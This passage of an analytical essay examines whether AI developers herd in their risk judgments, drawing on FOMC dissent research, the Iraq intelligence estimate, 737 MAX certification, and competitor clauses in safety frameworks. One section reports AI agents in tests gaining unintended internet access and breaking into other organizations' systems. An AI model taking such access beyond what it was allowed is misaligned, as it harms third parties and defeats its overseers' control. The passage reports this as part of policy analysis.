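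Investors who understand the incentive will leave their estimate at 50% when the second chief agrees. But if they would still take a dissent at face value, dissenting brings at most 46.7%, so the chief doesn't dissent. The pressure to agree is greater if nobody ever finds out whether the model was safe, which is likely when the danger is a small chance of catastrophe. Investors who took both statements at face value would then estimate 60% for a chief who agreed and 33% for one who didn't.

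Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required good judges' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. Suppose the two tests are independent and everybody starts out 55% sure that the model is safe. If the first chief gets a safe result and the second gets a dangerous one, the results cancel out and the second chief is still 55% sure. So after a safe first result, a second chief who wants to be proved right will say "safe" whatever the second test showed.

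This resembles an ordinary information cascade but can be worse. If a catastrophe would do ten times as much harm as a successful release would do good, a developer weighing benefits against harms would see a 45% chance of danger as an overwhelming reason to hold back. But a chief whose reputation depends only on predicting the outcome correctly has no reason to consider how large the harm would be.

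### Wanting to seem typical

Some people conform to seem like everyone else, whether or not it makes them look competent. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2026) studies people who want others to think their preferences are typical. AI developers might similarly want officials and customers to see them as neither reckless nor timid.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone knows the group's average preference. Each person loses the square of the distance between their action and the one they prefer, plus c times the square of how far from average they seem to be. They then move only part of the way from the average to their preferred action. The share is:

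(1 + √(1 − 4c)) / 2

With c at 0.16, people go 80% of the way from the average to their true preference, and with c at 0.25 they go half of the way. If c is any larger, everyone chooses the average. The drop is sudden because observers correct for the shading. When people go only halfway, observers correctly read a gap of five points as a real difference of ten, so even a small departure carries a large penalty. An outsider who knew c could use the same arithmetic to recover people's true preferences up to the threshold, but not beyond it, because everyone's choice is then the same.

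When people are unsure about both the facts and their peers' preferences, and want strongly enough to seem typical, their choices become permanently uninformative about both. Learning more about the facts may not help. Orzach cites an experiment in which students who learned what their classmates really thought about drinking drank about 40% less than students who heard about the health risks. AI developers who privately worry might likewise respond more to learning that their rivals worry too than to another alarming test result.

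Orzach also notes that if people wanted only to act alike, rather than to seem alike, they would learn efficiently no matter how strong that wish was. This supports the proposal to defer in action, because the wish to seem like-minded is what destroys information. But the result depends on people choosing from a continuous scale. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated scientists had only two options, and their wish to act alike was enough to stop them learning.

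### Exaggerating to move the group

If developers act on the average of their reported estimates, as in the earlier example of three developers, the most worried one has a reason to exaggerate. When most estimates are low, the least worried developer has much less power to move the average. Suppose five developers put the risk from a planned model at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 20%, for an average of 8%. A report of 80% from the most worried would raise the average to 20%, but even a report of zero from the least worried would lower it only to 7.6%. The other developers will come to expect exaggeration and discount any high figure, including an honest one.

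If the group acts on the median instead, the figure is 6%, and it stays there whether the most worried developer reports 20% or 100%. A developer above the median can change it only by reporting something below it, which moves the group's figure further from its own. The reverse holds for a developer below the median. So a developer that wants the group's figure to be close to its own has no reason to misreport. Exaggerating could still help if it persuaded the developer in the middle to change its estimate. The median also has the same drawback as a majority vote, because the one developer that found the real danger may have no effect on the result.

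### What central bankers say and how they vote

The Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, faces all of these pressures when it sets the country's main short-term interest rate. Seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks discuss the decision, but only twelve of the nineteen vote at any meeting. Participants also submit their own forecasts, which the Federal Reserve publishes without names. This comes close to letting people defer to the group's decision while still reporting their own estimates.

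Between 1989 and 1997, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views in turn, and the committee then voted. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the views with the votes. In her corrected figures, voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of the votes were dissents. (Older accounts give a rate of spoken disagreement of around 30%, which came from an error in the original article.)

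These percentages correspond to about 86 spoken objections by voting members and 55 dissenting votes. Each vote covered both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future changes, so some of the 55 may have been only about the leaning. At least a third of the voters who objected to the rate therefore still voted for it.

The gap between spoken and formal dissent is wider over a longer period. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that 22% of 5,570 spoken recommendations from 1970 to 2008 differed from the final decision, compared with a 7% rate of dissent in formal votes. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes many meetings at which members proposed two or more different policies but few voted against the outcome.

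Members who objected and then voted yes were not necessarily dishonest. Meade suggests some thought their disagreement too small to justify a dissent. Others may have feared frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or felt they should support a chairman who had to defend the policy before Congress. They may also have hoped speaking up would influence the next decision. In Cohen's terms, they accepted a policy without believing it was the best one. Meade found a similar gap in earlier research on the late nineteenth-century US Supreme Court, where justices disagreed in 40% of votes at their private conferences but dissented from only 9% of official decisions.

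It is harder to tell whether the spoken objections changed anything. The original abstract of *The FOMC* reports that the committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposals unmodified, which suggests that the objections had little effect. But Iaryczower and colleagues point out that the chair's proposal generally matches the majority view in the discussion. A chair may adjust a proposal in response to objections before making it, or take them into account at the next meeting, and neither would appear in the votes.

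### What happened when the discussion became public

Until 1993, almost all members thought the staff erased the tapes of their meetings after using them to write the minutes. That October, under pressure from Congress, Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they knew it would be published.

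Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee spoke against Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published. This was true of proposals on both the interest rate and the likely direction of future policy. In a later summary, Meade and Stasavage reported that votes, which had always been public, did not change. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favor. Their words and votes matched more closely because they objected less, though somebody reading only the later transcripts might mistake this for greater candor.

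Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that transparency had a benefit as well as a cost. They used software to sort speech by topic and compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, because newcomers have more reputation to build. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newcomers began to cite more numbers and cover more topics. In the policy discussion that followed, they interjected less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language.

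Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by whether other members later took up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential, especially with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That is plausible, but the measure tracks what members talked about, not whether they were right. A member can give the committee excellent inflation figures and still keep quiet about what they imply.

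Iaryczower and colleagues try to measure accuracy directly. They also find that disagreement fell after 1993, by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents. But they estimate that publication made members' recommendations more accurate overall, though less accurate in booms. In their model, members who wanted to appear competent and unbiased suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates.

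No record shows which recommendation was right at each meeting, so this estimate relies heavily on the model. It also concerns the accuracy of individual members, who can become more accurate while the group's combined judgment loses information, as with the Estimize earnings forecasts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a committee loses insight whenever a disagreement disappears, since some disagreements come from bias.

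In 2007 Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began naming members in the minutes of its policy meetings, which it then published after a much shorter delay of about ten days. The six members of its board each argued and voted for their own view, and nobody expected them to be unanimous. Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, found that members explained themselves more fully and cited more data and research once they were named. But they made about 13 fewer contributions per meeting than otherwise expected, a large drop given an average of 17 over the whole period, and their votes diverged less. The bank also began publishing a forecast of its own interest rate that year, but the effects on what members said remained when the researchers left out passages about the forecast.

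Naming members also made them more consistent. They referred to their own earlier positions more often and repeated more of the same arguments from one meeting to the next. In 125 sets of minutes, Apel and colleagues found only two remarks in which a member pointed out a change from an earlier position, and both came before the bank published names. An AI developer that publishes risk estimates under its own name could similarly come to use later estimates mainly to defend its first, even if the first was honest.

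### Forecasts without names

The American committee's forecasts should be freer of these pressures, since the public cannot immediately tell who made them. Rülke and Tillmann (2011), in *Do FOMC members herd?*, found no herding in members' forecasts of growth and unemployment. They found strong evidence that members moved away from one another's figures when forecasting inflation, and that non-voting members did so more than voters.

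Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus, while those who wanted lower rates forecast less. That pattern alone doesn't prove exaggeration, because anyone who honestly expects high inflation will tend to want higher rates. The difference between voters and non-voters is more suspicious, because most regional presidents take turns voting and a president without a vote can still influence the decision through a forecast. Nakazono (2012) similarly found that governors, who always vote, stayed close to the committee's previous consensus, while the regional presidents moved away from it.

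Leaving out names thus weakens the motive to please the public but not the motive to influence colleagues. To outsiders, votes make the committee look more united than it is, while exaggerated forecasts make it look more divided. If members exaggerate in both directions by similar amounts, the average forecast may still be accurate, but the range will be too wide.

A recent Federal Reserve decision illustrates how hard it is to combine honest dissent with common action. *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), a commentary for investors, observed that two members voted against cutting interest rates in December 2025, while six members' forecasts implied that they opposed the cut. It called the other four "silent dissenters". But non-voting members submit forecasts too, so some of the four may not have had a vote.

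Open dissent has also become more common. Unanimity was a custom, so it could change without a new rule. Apel and colleagues note that in September 2024 a governor dissented for the first time since 2005, and that governors' dissents in 2025 reached their highest level since the late 1990s.

Over several decades, members of this committee have kept views of their own while supporting a common policy, and have stated many of those views honestly. Unlike an AI developer, a member who loses the vote cannot act alone by setting a different interest rate. Nobody has to trust dissenters to comply, so their dissent threatens only the appearance of unity. If a developer announces that it considers a model safe but will hold it back for the sake of the group, its rivals have to wonder how long it will keep its word. The committee can also reverse a mistaken rate within weeks, and its members don't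 compete for customers. But they all receive the same staff forecasts before each meeting, so even nineteen honest members would share the staff's errors.

### One bureau's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. They wrote it in about three weeks, as Congress prepared to vote on war. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that most agencies believed it had restarted its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

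In a dissent among the estimate's main conclusions, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had said that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. It doubted that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and it called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The bureau was right on these points, although it too believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to preserve its nuclear capability.

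The dissent was honest, and every reader of the classified estimate could see it, though the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its 2004 report on the prewar assessments that the bureau's comment on African uranium appeared about 60 pages from the passage it disputed. The agencies also issued a public version, which did not name the dissenting agencies and referred only to "some" specialists who thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. The committee concluded that by removing such qualifications the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public.

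Even the objections about the tubes were less independent than they seemed. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had the most expertise in centrifuges, also thought the tubes were probably for something else. But the State Department's bureau said in its dissent that it accepted the Energy Department's technical view, so the two objections rested largely on one analysis. Deferring to the experts was sensible, and the deference was easy to detect because the bureau named its source. The Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

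On biological weapons, the bureau printed no dissent. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that nearly all of the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence had questioned him and passed his account to an American defense agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it. Analysts in several agencies could study those reports separately and reach the same conclusion without copying one another. The right to dissent did not help them because they had no other good evidence to base a dissent on.

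The only American intelligence official who had met Curveball before the war was a Defense Department employee working with the CIA. According to the Senate committee, he emailed a superior in February 2003 to question Curveball's reliability, just before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. The superior replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. The official's doubts were on record, but only in emails that Powell never saw.

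The Senate committee reprinted memos in which the State Department's bureau objected to dozens of claims in drafts of Powell's speech. Many of those claims were removed, and the speech did not mention African uranium, though the mobile laboratories stayed in. The bureau's dissent had some effect on Powell, whom it worked for directly, but the estimate's main judgments and the decision to go to war did not change.

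These agencies serve one government, which can order them to share their sources and tell them how to print a disagreement. Rival AI companies have no common superior to do either. They would also have more to lose from dissenting, because it could make their own products harder to sell, a risk that a bureau doubting a claim about Iraq does not face. The companies do have the advantage of direct access to the AI models they are judging, whereas most of the analysts could not question Curveball.

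### One certification for many regulators

Aviation regulators deliberately rely on one another's work. The country where a manufacturer is based examines a new aircraft in detail, and other countries accept much of that examination under international agreements instead of repeating it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approved it later that month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

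In both accidents, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign or international aviation authorities to review the certification with its own experts. Their Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function for evaluation. The FAA knew too little about the system and was too little involved to independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

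Foreign regulators had therefore relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf but are paid by the company. The number of national approvals was a misleading sign of the aircraft's safety, because there had been almost no independent assessments of MCAS.

Some people did have doubts about the 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Separately, FAA specialists formally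 objected that the MAX's rudder cables had too little protection from engine debris, but their managers overruled them.

The regulators' deference ended quickly after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the European agency followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head said that no other authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding, but the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Most regulators had acted on suspicion, and probably on one another's example as well. This imitation favoured caution, and it was right. It was also easy to defend at the time, because a regulator that grounds an aircraft by mistake can let it fly again.

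The European agency then stopped relying on the FAA for this aircraft. It announced that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and conduct its own wider review of the flight controls, and in 2020 it ran its own test flights. It let the MAX return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. It accepted the same basic repair but added two conditions of its own. Pilots could disable a false stall warning that shakes the control column and might distract them, and they temporarily could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on making the sensor system more resilient.

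Of these cases, the European review is the clearest example of a separate judgment that was public and had practical effects. The agency needed its own engineers, access to Boeing's data, and the legal power to keep the aircraft grounded until it was satisfied. It could carry out the review without thinking the FAA incompetent. Skeptics could question its motives because it also regulates Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, but the conditions it set were specific enough for other engineers to evaluate.

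The European agency could protect passengers in Europe by withholding approval there, even while the MAX was flying again in the United States. An AI developer that examines a rival's system would rarely have such power. Once a company publishes a model's weights, a rival's refusal to release a similar model protects nobody. The European review also came after two crashes had shown every regulator that the original certification was wrong. Before then, the agency had the same legal power to examine MCAS itself, but relying on the FAA took less effort and had usually worked.

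## How far do AI developers already follow one another?

Unlike aviation regulators, AI developers have no agreement to accept one another's examinations, but some have written safety frameworks under which a rival's conduct can change their own. A safety framework sets out what dangerous abilities a company will test for and how it will protect a model that has them. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, read the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six refer, explicitly or by implication, to competitor-relative marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rivals' released models already pose. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

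### Clauses about competitors

Any estimate of added risk needs a baseline. To decide whether a model helps novices make a known biological weapon, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, according to the text that METR quotes. If developers instead compare their models with a rival's newest one, a reckless release by that rival makes every other company's model look less dangerous, even though those models haven't changed.

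Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic made this condition much easier to meet. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections, because the extra risk from doing so would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

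OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

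Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of protective measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the argument that some measures benefit society only if all relevant developers take them. It also reserved the right to apply weaker security to a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This last position is the easiest to defend, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if a thief can download an equally capable model.

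Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models released in the same week could both escape that definition, since either alone would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner can argue that its negligence made no difference, yet some courts would hold them all liable. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools, which could include rivals' models, but they give little detail.

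All six companies adopted this kind of wording between October 2024 and April 2025, starting with Anthropic. Four of them published in February 2025, when a promise that many AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul was due. That deadline explains the timing, which might otherwise suggest copying. The companies could still have borrowed the wording from one another, or worked it out separately because they all faced the same problem.

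### The case for matching a rival

The companies argue, with some justification, that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's poorly protected model, strict protections on other models cost money and inconvenience honest users without making anybody safer. A company that keeps its protections may also lose customers to the careless rival, giving that rival more money and influence.

The argument holds fully only if everyone who wants to misuse a model knows about the less protected one and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people each try once to misuse either a developer's model or a rival's equally capable one. The developer's protections stop 90% of attempts, and the rival's stop 10%. If all 100 people use the rival's model, 90 succeed whatever the developer does. If 30 of them use the developer's model because it is better known, 66 succeed in total. If the developer then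 weakens its protections so that they stop only 20% of attempts, still more than the rival's, 87 succeed.

Before relying on one of these clauses, a company must judge that its rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that the model lacks equivalent protections, and that weakening the company's own protections would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider each of these judgments very difficult.

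Companies struggle to judge even their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model required them. A company judging a rival's model might have to rely on published test scores, which can exaggerate performance or come from tests that aren't comparable. A rival's protections are even harder to assess, because companies keep some confidential and may reach the same result by different techniques.

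How much a second careless company adds to total risk depends on the kind of harm. An attacker might combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone. Harm from chatbots that give bad medical advice grows with the number of people who use them, so a second careless company adds to it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, or higher if they could help each other.

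If each of the three judgments is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. A company can also choose which rival to compare itself with. If it has eleven rivals and a 10% chance of wrongly judging any given one dangerously careless, it has a 69% chance of misjudging at least one in this way. This is another form of the unilateralist's curse, because the rival that looks most careless sets the standard, just as the most optimistic developer decides whether a model is released.

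Standards could fall even if every judgment were correct. If one company abandons its protections, others may quickly lower theirs to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger protections than a careless rival limits this decline somewhat, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not take turns undercutting each other. But both could still lower their protections to just above those of the worst company.

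The decline could also be gradual. If twelve companies in turn each make a change that raises total risk by 10%, which each considers small, the total more than triples. Williams and colleagues think both kinds of decline are plausible, especially if no regulator tracks the total. They contrast the AI clauses with practice in other industries, and find it hard to imagine an airline asking to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare systems with one another, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

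### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide measures if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

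A weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one is right, but all five have a reason to continue. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It changed its policy because of what it expected competitors to do. If all developers did the same, standards could fall without anybody having defected first.

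The new policy contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The third covers protections in general.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
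| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Unlike the 2024 clause, these promises use competitors to raise Anthropic's standards rather than lower them. But they don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely case. If four competitors each independently have an 80% chance of being careful, all four will be careful only 41% of the time. One careless competitor is enough to stop the promise to match them from applying, just as one company can block a joint pause.

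Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and the July version adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. Holden Karnofsky, who took significant responsibility for the change, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

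Karnofsky is right that the old text let Anthropic abandon its standard, but Anthropic needed a reason to do so. Now it isn't bound by the industry-wide standard until it has evidence about its competitors.

The rewrite may have made honest reporting easier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* discusses the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. There is no evidence that the consequences of a different finding influenced this one, but outsiders could not easily check.

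This is a problem for any arrangement in which developers are supposed to report honestly and then act on their reports. The more an estimate would hurt the company that makes it, the more tempted the company is to adjust it. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that do not automatically stop anything, so it has less to lose by being candid, but what it reports also has less effect on what it does.

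OpenAI's framework changed less, at least at first. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on 1 September the company used the existing framework, which includes the April 2025 clause on competitors, to conclude that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. By November it had added safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use.

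The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached their own danger limits, with some citing conditions about competitors. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not neutral, but seven outside experts graded the companies. The index credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, but urged it to restore its pledge to pause.

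The four companies' similar retreats from their promises could be herding, but it is equally possible that each company found on its own, as dangerous capabilities came closer, that its promises would soon be hard to keep.

### Copying, competing or seeing the same evidence

Two developers may act alike because one trusts the other's judgment, because one fears losing customers, or because both have seen the same evidence. Only the first is herding in belief. Researchers could tell the three apart by looking at when a developer's private estimate changes.

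| Why a developer moves with its rival | When its own estimate of risk changes | When its conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| It trusts the rival's judgment | After the rival's view becomes known | After the rival's view becomes known |
| It fears losing business | It doesn't change | After the rival acts |
| It has seen the same evidence | After the evidence appears | After the evidence appears |

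The most useful case is when a rival changes course without new evidence about risk, for example because it has run short of money. A developer that relied only on evidence it shared with the rival would keep both its risk estimate and its conduct the same, while a developer under competitive pressure would change its conduct but not its estimate.

Competition can spread good practices too. Amodei has described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The companies may still think it useless and adopt it only to attract staff.

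In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters and respond to a preference that hardly anybody held. The blogger also objects that by competing to build powerful AI in order to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to compete on both the AI and the example.

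### Four leaders agree in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly when safeguards could not keep up. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him.

The four leaders' quick agreement doesn't by itself show that they were following one another. Suppose they would agree this quickly 80% of the time if they were copying one another, and 60% if they were reacting to the same events. An observer who initially thought both explanations equally likely should now put the chance of copying at 57%, only slightly above the original 50%.

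The leaders' earlier statements and actions are more informative. By the time the Future of Life Institute published its index in July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option of a pause. Hassabis warned in July that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, according to Business Standard, and proposed a body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling in August. On 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the industry would have to either keep its monitoring up to date with accelerating progress or coordinate to slow down.

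Developers also had plenty of public evidence in common. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had gained unintended internet access and broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic announced that a review of its own tests had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In 2023, when models were less capable, Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down. He said he changed his mind because there is now much more evidence about what current systems can do and how they fail.

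This makes it unlikely that Altman or Hassabis became worried because Amodei was. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already cooperating on safety, so the four statements were not separate opinions. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, gave reporters no details of that work, so we can't tell whether the companies exchanged evidence or settled on a common position.

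Amodei's essay may also have made it easier for the others to speak. The first company to say that its industry is moving too fast risks looking weak or disloyal, and a company that agrees later takes less of a risk. In Orzach's terms, someone who wants to seem typical can freely express worry once a prominent rival has. People can therefore follow one another in what they say even if they already held the same view.

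They did not agree about everything. Amodei wanted the US government to consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, but Lehane thought it unnecessary. Musk suggested that competitors review one another's models, while Hassabis preferred a standards body. These differences suggest that the leaders had thought separately about what to do, though they could still share a mistake about the size of the danger.

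The four leaders could have agreed because they share interests, not because they share evidence. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading developers keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Gomez has his own interest, since Cohere would have to follow those rules, but his objection is reasonable because all four leaders could benefit from expensive requirements that smaller companies cannot meet.

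Dated internal estimates of catastrophic risk would largely show whether the companies responded to common evidence or deferred to one another. If each company's estimate rose after the July incidents and hardly moved after 12 September, common evidence would be the better explanation. If the estimates rose only after Amodei's essay, or after the companies began their talks, deference would be more likely. Estimates from a company that knew about the incidents but had no part in the talks would be a useful comparison. Public endorsements can't replace these records, because chief executives time them for many reasons besides the evidence.

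### High risk, conditional restraint

Amodei called for much more than he promised to do alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. The common limits he wanted on the pace of progress depended on the other leading companies and on governments. The Future of Life Institute had noticed the same dependence in earlier calls for a pause, which would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Those calls didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

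So the leaders were describing great danger while their companies went on building. This resembles deferring in action while reporting one's own estimate, but the leaders were going along with the group's conduct rather than its judgment. If all four believe that slower progress would be better, a developer that deferred to their judgment would slow down. The leaders are closer to Weatherall and O'Connor's simulated scientists, who could all know that another action was better and still copy what their neighbors were doing.

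Developers largely agree that the pace is too fast, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, which arises when developers disagree.

Suppose each of five developers gains 2 if all five slow down, loses 3 if it slows down and any rival doesn't, and gets 0 if it continues. A developer should slow down only if the chance that all four rivals will join it is above 60%. If the rivals decide independently, it needs to be about 88% sure of each one. Believable statements of worry can help by raising each developer's confidence that the others will slow down. Conditional promises that rivals believe are therefore more valuable than critics sometimes allow.

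Developers may have reasons not to trust one another's public commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice. A developer is more likely to convince its rivals by giving up something valuable.

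Some developers have paused or delayed work on their models. OpenAI acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

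The companies' restraint did not depend entirely on their rivals. OpenAI paused after incidents with its own models, so it would probably have had reason to stop regardless. Anthropic acted without an incident. But each company may have found it easier to wait because the other was waiting too, and their announcements don't show how long either would have held back alone.

A developer's conduct can differ from what its leaders think best. In November 2026, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Amodei explained that even a limited delay would stop a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. Competition probably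 explains much of the difference, because a legal requirement would also bind rivals, whereas a company that waits alone loses ground to them.

Amodei didn't lower his recommendation to match what his company was doing. This is modest evidence that a developer can publicly hold a separate view while competing, even after a stock market listing, which Anthropic completed that month. It goes further than the laboratory experiments, which could follow people for only about an hour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development, which could make the gap between his recommendation and the company's actions easier to track.

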